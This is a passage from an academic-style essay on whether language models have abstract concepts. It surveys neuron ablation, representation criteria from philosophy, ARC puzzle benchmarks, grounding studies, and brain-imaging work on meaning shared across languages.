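Wilam draws the whole set of prompts twice, keeping the core constructions but changing their surroundings, and measures how far apart the two profiles are:

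distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

If the two draws have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2, which becomes the unit of noise. Two constructions whose profiles have a similarity of 0.5 are 1 apart, or five units. There are also nine checks, two of which a model must pass before anyone interprets its profiles. In one of these, Wilam shuffles the labels of the two kinds of prompt, and the real profile must be clearly stronger than what remains after the shuffle.

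Even with this much control, the choice of texts affects the results. When Wilam changed the proportions of the surrounding details, the typical profile moved by 2.34 units of noise. A different definition of a neuron's ordinary behaviour also picked out different neurons. These findings support testingthewaters's objection and give a rough size for the effect in one small model.

The same design could be used to study concepts in several languages. Researchers could compare sentences in which "small" refers to size with sentences about small talk or small print, do the same for "petit" and "小", and take the 5 per cent of neurons that respond most in each language. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 5 per cent. If the sets from two samples of English prompts overlapped by 80 per cent, and the English and Chinese sets by 40 per cent, the languages would share a good part of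 the response but clearly not all of it. This method measures only how neurons respond, so researchers would still have to silence the neurons to learn whether the model uses them.

### What this means for ablation

If Cammarata is right that nine in ten poles have one main job, ablation results would be easier to interpret, because researchers could read through a set of silenced neurons one by one. Chen and colleagues' shared set for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3,700 neurons by their definition, few enough for an automatic system to label. The labels might not favour abstract thought, however. If most neurons in a tipping-point set turned out to promote words like "critical" and "threshold", the set would be a vocabulary list, which would count against the claim that it holds a pattern. Researchers would also need to explain Nordfors's observation that most neurons contribute to several patterns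 and topics. Those contributions might come from weak activations, or the neurons' main jobs might be much narrower than a pattern, such as promoting a word that many topics need.

The result on weak activations also helps with choosing a value to replace a neuron's activation. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in a model's experts did little harm, so zero seems to be a fairly neutral value for most neurons on most tokens. Zero is still a bad choice for a neuron that is always strongly active, like the scaling unit in the toy model.

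If neurons are more mixed than Cammarata thinks, silencing the neurons for one concept will damage others too. That weakens any argument based on the size of the damage, including the rises in perplexity from silencing shared neurons. It does less to weaken a selective result, in which silencing removes a pattern but leaves the topic intact, or the reverse. Mixed neurons make such results harder to get, so if they occurred regularly on texts that nobody had picked for the purpose, they would still be evidence that the pattern and the topic depend on partly different neurons.

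The numbers from inneratom-ai matter most when an ablation has no effect. Nordfors silenced between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons at a time in a model with 27 billion parameters, while the Gemma model of the same size needs 286,000 for each token. The two models differ, but Nordfors's ablations probably left many of the neurons the model was using active, so a concept that survives them may depend on those neurons.

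A model could have neurons that each respond to a single idea and still lack the concept of debt. It could have one neuron for lenders, another for repayment and a third for forgiveness, each responding only to that idea in every language. To represent the fact that a forgiven debt no longer has to be repaid, the model would also have to connect these neurons in the right way, and labeling each one separately would not show whether it does.

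## From shared function to concepts in the cognitive sense

To understand debt, a model has to connect lending, repayment and forgiveness in the right way. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several requirements for this kind of understanding. Some concern a single part of a system, such as whether a group of neurons represents debts at all. Others concern what the whole system can do with the idea.

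### When a part represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents something:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the thing.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the thing.

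The information criterion is easy to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples of smoke carrying information about fire and thermometers carrying information about temperature. Neurons that are active on "debt", "dette" and "债务" carry information about debt in the same sense, and a probe can find it. But a probe can also find information that the model never uses, so testing the use criterion requires an intervention.

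Unlike a mere sign, such as smoke from a fire, a representation can be wrong. Suppose a model is given a story in which Ana gives Ben ten euros for his birthday, the debt neurons become active, and the model outputs that Ben should pay her back. The neurons have then represented a gift as a loan, which explains the model's mistake.

Two of these points are disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. The same neurons might then represent debt when the model answers a question but not when it translates one, which makes the claim that they represent debt less general and so less useful as an explanation. That paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, as does *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The 2024 paper sets standards for beliefs, and one it adds is coherence. For example, a model that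 represents "Ana owes Ben ten euros" as true should represent "Ana owes Ben nothing" as false.

Some shared features already meet the first two criteria. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's features for size with features for temperature, its answers changed to match in three languages. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but a system can use a representation of size without being able to do much else with the idea.

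### What the whole system must be able to do

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that someone who can think that Ana is in debt and that Ben is tall must also be able to think that Ben is in debt and that Ana is tall. He called this the Generality Constraint. He also thought that all of a person's thoughts about being in debt must use a single ability, so someone who had learned "Ana is in debt" and "Ben is in debt" as two unrelated formulas would not have the concept of being in debt.

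Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point against neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. They argued that a network could easily learn one sentence without the other, so networks don't explain why people who understand one always understand the other, unless the networks happen to implement a system of symbols. Similarly, there are 12 ways for one person in a group of four to owe money to another, and a system that has the concept of owing should understand all 12, even if it has read about only a few.

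Large models recombine words very well without built-in symbols, better than many critics of neural networks expected. But Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an architecture that guarantees this ability, and a neural network's architecture doesn't. A model that handles 11 of the 12 cases may still fail the last one, so researchers have to test it.

A concept should also carry over to new subjects. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), a good analogy carries over relations between things, not their individual properties. In the analogy between an atom and the solar system, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, but the sun's yellow color doesn't carry over. People also prefer to carry over connected relations, such as an attraction and the circling it causes.

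For debt, the connected relations are that lending creates an obligation, repaying ends it, and the lender can cancel it. All of them carry over to the island where neighbours lend each other days of work. Fewer carry over to "sleep debt", which builds up and can be repaid by sleeping but has no lender to forgive it. Someone with the concept can see where the analogy holds and where it stops. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed AI research on such abilities in 2021 and concluded that no system came anywhere near forming abstractions and analogies as people do. Her group has done much of the testing since then.

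### What psychologists mean by an abstract concept

Psychologists usually call a concept concrete if people can perceive the things it applies to, as with "cat" and "table". *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives "justice", "theory" and "availability" as examples of abstract concepts, which lack such a referent. "Debt" is abstract in this sense, but "book" and "lemon", which Dumas and colleagues transferred between languages, are concrete. A state can therefore be independent of language and still represent a concrete concept.

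In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (May 2026) applied a psychological definition of a concept to probes. Following prototype theory, they defined a concept as an entity with a set of features that determine what belongs to it. They wrote definitions for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and from each one a language model produced pairs of short texts with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambition, while a remark that the followers need to see something does not. A second program, which had matched human labels more than 90 per cent of the time, then relabelled the texts.

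The researchers trained probes on seven models, using between 8,000 and 16,000 texts per concept. In the middle of Llama-3-8B, the probe for ambition was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent when they scrambled the training labels. However, a probe given only the average of the word vectors before the first layer was right 87 per cent of the time. Most of the ambition in these texts can therefore be detected from their vocabulary alone.

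Abdelwahab and colleagues reply with longer stories, in which only two of 32 sentences involve the concept. The model's state at the latest word tracked those two sentences, but a running average over the whole story did not. This is some evidence that the model does more than collect words, although averaging over a long story will obscure any two sentences. Comparing the model's state with an average over the last dozen words would be a stronger test.

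A definition of this kind treats having a concept as being able to sort examples. A probe for debt built in the same way could separate stories about loans from stories about gifts, which would meet Harding's information criterion. But it couldn't show whether the model can infer what follows from a loan.

### The concept of a debt, requirement by requirement

The table gives the most favourable result that each method could produce for a group of neurons or features thought to stand for debt.

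| Requirement | Ablation | Patching | Features | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | No direct evidence | The copied state brings a debt into a story without one | A feature is active on loans and quiet on gifts | Answers differ for loans and gifts |
| The model uses it | Questions about debts fail, and similar ones about gifts don't | The answer changes to fit the copied debt | Weakening the feature changes the answer | No evidence about which part is in use |
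| It can misrepresent | Removing it corrects a mistake about a gift | A state from a loan makes the model demand repayment of a gift | The feature is active on a gift that the model takes for a loan | The model demands repayment of a gift |
| Combines freely | The damage is the same whoever owes whom | Exchanging lender and borrower reverses the answer | One feature for owing works with any two people | The model understands all 12 pairings of four people |
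| Supports inference | The model no longer sees that a forgiven debt is over | Changing "unpaid" to "forgiven" changes the amount owed to zero | A circuit leads from the loan and the forgiveness to "nothing owed" | The model solves new problems about debts |
| Carries over | The same neurons matter for loans and favours | A state from a loan works in a story about favours | The same features are active on both | The model says who is behind on the island |

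An entry in one column often needs support from another. A feature that activates on text about loans might only promote the word "debt", much as the "John" neuron promotes a name. Ablating the feature could reveal this if the model still answers correctly whenever the answer doesn't contain "debt".

No internal method can establish on its own that a concept combines freely. The Generality Constraint covers everything a thinker can think, while an intervention examines one part of the model on one set of prompts. Ablating the debt neurons can disrupt the model's understanding of "Ana owes Ben" only if the model understood the sentence before. To learn whether it also understands the other 11 pairings, researchers have to test it on them. They also have to test whether it can use the concept in inferences and apply it to new subjects, because ablation can remove only an ability that the model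 has already shown.

Behaviour is not enough either, at least on Evans's view. A model might get all 12 pairings right by 12 unrelated routes, and no set of correct answers would reveal this. If switching off one small group of neurons disrupted all 12 pairings but did not affect answers to equally hard questions about gifts, that would be good evidence of a single ability. The search for shared parts matters most to the question of concepts here, because it can show that a model's correct answers have a common source.

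### Is the right role enough?

Functionalists hold that a state is a concept solely because of its causal role. On this view, a state in a model is a concept of debt if it arises whenever someone borrows, disappears on repayment or forgiveness, and leads to the right conclusions in between, even though the model runs on silicon. The view is appealing because nobody can point to anything else in people's heads that turns a state with this role into a concept.

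The classic objection is Ned Block's imaginary machine from 1981, which some philosophers call Blockhead. It holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and few people would say that it understands anything. Functionalists can reply that the machine has the right outputs but not the right internal states. Its table has a separate entry for every conversation about debt, and those entries have no part in common. On this reply, evidence of shared parts counts in favour of language models, because such parts are one way they differ from a table.

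It is harder to say how much of a concept's role a state has to play. A person's concept of debt is connected to bank balances, court orders and worry, while a model's states mostly connect text with other text. Functionalists disagree about whether the role includes such links to the world. If it does, a model that could make and receive payments would be closer to having the concept of debt than the same model without that ability, even if nothing inside it had changed.

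*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three tiers, each with its own kind of mechanism. In conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that unites the many appearances of one thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects features into facts and tracks how those facts change. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers many facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. With debts, the first tier would be recognising that "he still owes me" and "dette" concern the same thing, the second would be knowing that Ana owes Ben ten euros until she pays, and the third would be having a general procedure for settling any set of debts.

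Their main example of the conceptual tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model. The feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge.

Sceptics object that any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and a variable that correlates with the bridge need not be about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the feature also affects what the model says about the bridge. They add that training selects internal states for what they do, which gives the states a function they can fail to perform. Their point about the causal role is persuasive. The model's claim to be the bridge is weaker evidence of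 misrepresentation than a mistake it made unaided would be, because the researchers forced the feature on.

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models contain sophisticated mechanisms alongside memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb. They therefore don't place the models as a whole on one tier, and hold that one has to ask which of these produces a particular answer. This is more useful than a general verdict, and it allows for a model that has the principle for arithmetic but only scattered facts about debts.

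The name of the first tier, "conceptual understanding", is more debatable. The model with only a multilingual dictionary entry for debt would qualify, because the same neurons respond to "debt", "dette" and "债务" and influence its output, although it can't work out who owes whom. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that this is why they have higher tiers. But most psychologists expect somebody with the concept of debt to draw at least the simplest inferences from it, so they would place the concept in a higher tier.

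### Grounding, and the word "thought"

Theories of grounded cognition hold that the sensory, emotional and social experiences people link to a concept are part of its meaning. A system that has only read about debt would then lack part of what debt means, however well it reasons. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether models at least make the same links as people. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each, as psychologists had earlier asked volunteers to do. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and purely verbal association. They then counted how often each category came up for each noun and calculated how well the models' counts correlated with people's.

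The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better. In a second experiment with different words, the correlations were 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

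When the researchers instead asked models to rate words directly for qualities such as emotion, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. Two Gemma 3 models also had features that tracked some of these qualities, and strengthening those features made the models produce more properties of that kind. The models therefore have much of the information but don't produce it unprompted. Two people can also have the same concept and associate different things with it, as a banker and someone who has gone bankrupt might with debt. The figure of 0.97 describes groups, and any single person would match the average less closely.

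Defenders of the models can also point out that a debt consists largely of rules and records, which people learn about through language. This argument works quite well for debt but less well for envy, since someone who had never felt anything like envy would seem to be missing something more important than a few associations.

Other critics object to the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues concluded that shared neurons support "abstract thought", and Nordfors suggested that patterns kept separate from topics are the mechanism of intelligence. "Thought" normally implies drawing conclusions, but Chen and colleagues measured perplexity and Nordfors measured the naming of patterns. Readers who see the word "thought" are likely to conclude that the model reasons with its shared neurons, which is still in question. Researchers can reply that science often borrows words, such as "memory" for computers,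 but "memory" is harmless because no one takes it to mean that a computer recalls past experiences as a person does.

### The intended rule or a surface rule

A model may also reach right answers by a shortcut. Tests for shortcuts mostly use grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each with a transformed version, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

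In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to three models and asked for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 76 per cent of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run code. People, who saw pictures, did so for 73 per cent. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, worked on the examples for some other reason, or didn't work.

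In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The models' rules also referred more often to cells and rows, and less often to objects and shapes, than people's did.

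The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they couldn't have based rules on them. Even without the comparison, the results show that accuracy alone overstates how often the models use the intended idea.

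Accuracy can also understate how well a model identifies the rules. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule 40 per cent of the time but gave the right grid only 29 per cent of the time, so in some cases it found the rule but failed to apply it.

A stricter test is whether a model can use the same rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each ARC puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The equivalents for debt would be to define it, tell loans from gifts, invent a case, correct a faulty promissory note, and work out how a given set of debts could have arisen.

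On the ordinary version of 400 public puzzles, the five models scored between 63 and 89 per cent. They passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of those puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new, harder ones. Some of this drop comes simply from requiring five passes, because someone who passes each of five independent tests 90 per cent of the time will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent when given one kind of test five times. So most of these failures seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller part from having to use the rule in a new way.

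The researchers also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time on the public puzzles. A correct program will disagree with a wrong answer almost by definition, but the figure does show that the mistakes rarely come from consistently following a slightly different rule. The models answered each question in a new session, mostly with little time to reason, and nobody has measured how often people would pass all five tests.

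*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It did well on finding the centre (83 per cent) and badly on counting (33 per cent) and "same and different" (36 per cent). It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

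If the model always had either the whole rule or none of it, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles. That figure would have been about 1 per cent if success on each grid were independent of the others. The actual figure is between the two, so the model often has part of a rule, or has the whole rule and makes mistakes in applying it. An answer with even one wrong cell counts as wrong, so the scores don't show which of these happened.

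Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal state after it had read the examples. They measured how often two puzzles of the same kind had closer states than two puzzles of different kinds, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. In a middle layer, this score was 73 per cent when puzzles were grouped by the required action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64 per cent when they were grouped by the 16 ideas. The score for actions hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

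Qwen therefore represents something that many different puzzles have in common, though not quite what the designers intended. Mondorf and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the model relies on these states. They suggest shifting a state towards another group and checking whether the model then performs that group's action, which would connect an internal abstraction with a problem the model has to solve.

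Models look somewhat better in tests with words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models rules from invented languages, designed so that familiar word patterns would not lead to the right answer. In all three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction that the rules' meaning predicted, though less so for the harder ones. The paper explicitly does not claim that this demonstrates reasoning.

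*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task in which a hidden change reverses many answers at once. In some sessions, both models and people corrected their other answers after a single mistake. In other sessions, both relearned the answers gradually. The paper sorted the sessions by how accurate the answers were just after the first mistake, so the quick recovery in one group is partly a result of the sorting. Still, recovery from one mistake would be hard to explain if the models could learn each answer only separately. Together with the grid puzzles, these tests suggest that models form and use abstract rules, but less reliably than their ordinary scores imply.

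### A shared meaning component in the human brain

People certainly have concepts, which raises the question of whether their brains also handle meaning in the same way across languages. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published a large study of this question in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026. They combined existing brain scans of speakers of 12 languages with new scans of speakers of nine more, according to Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026). The preprint's abstract, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, gives a total of 51 participants.

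The researchers used multilingual language models as a common code. As Veerakone (2026), in *Many languages, one common neural code*, explains, they took the numbers with which a model represents a piece of language and trained a second program, an encoding model, to predict the brain's response from them. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁ × first number + w₂ × second number + …

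If a sentence has the numbers 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted response is 1.3. Researchers choose the weights that best predict the responses of speakers of some languages, then use the same weights for a language they left out when choosing them.

This worked for new languages, even those from a different language family. An earlier abstract of the project, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain* (2025), reports the result for 20 models. It suggests that the brain's responses to different languages share a component, which may well reflect meaning. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) had found something similar for English, Chinese and French in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, using models that each learned a different language. But all of their listeners heard the same story, so rises and falls in suspense could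 have produced some of the agreement.

The weights can transfer only if both the models and the brains have something in common across languages. The study therefore supports the view that the shared space in multilingual models reflects something about language and its content, and isn't only a by-product of how engineers train them. However, the result is evidence only of functional abstraction, because a correlation with brain activity can't show that a model draws inferences from what it represents. The shared component might also partly reflect how complex or predictable a passage is.

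The conclusion is also limited because the study predicted activity in the language network, and people may do most of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain. Fedorenko has argued this, partly from patients who have lost their language but can still do arithmetic and logic. If she is right, even a perfect match with this network would mainly show that models process language as people do, and would leave open whether they reason with concepts as people do.

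The parallel also doesn't extend to shared neurons. Dolan (2026), in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*, describes a study in the journal *Cell* that recorded single cells in bilingual people. Each language had its own patterns of cell activity, but the relations between word meanings were much the same in both. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* quotes the researchers as finding no "one-to-one translation cells". Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that the study had only four participants, all with epilepsy. If the finding holds, people have concepts that work in two languages without relying on the same cells for both, much as Zhou and colleagues could match two separate models by a rotation.

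The sharing is also incomplete. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that English-Chinese bilinguals use largely the same representations for both languages, but that each language alters the finer details. This fits what people know about translation. German uses "Schuld" for both guilt and debt, so a German speaker's idea of debt may have links that an English speaker's lacks. If people don't have a perfectly language-free concept of debt, we shouldn't expect a model to have one.

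*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study of sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Language models organised these meanings quite differently from people. "Ana owes Ben" and "Ben owes Ana" differ in the same way. Large models still have little trouble saying who should pay after reading either sentence, so they may well represent the difference, but in a different form from the brain.
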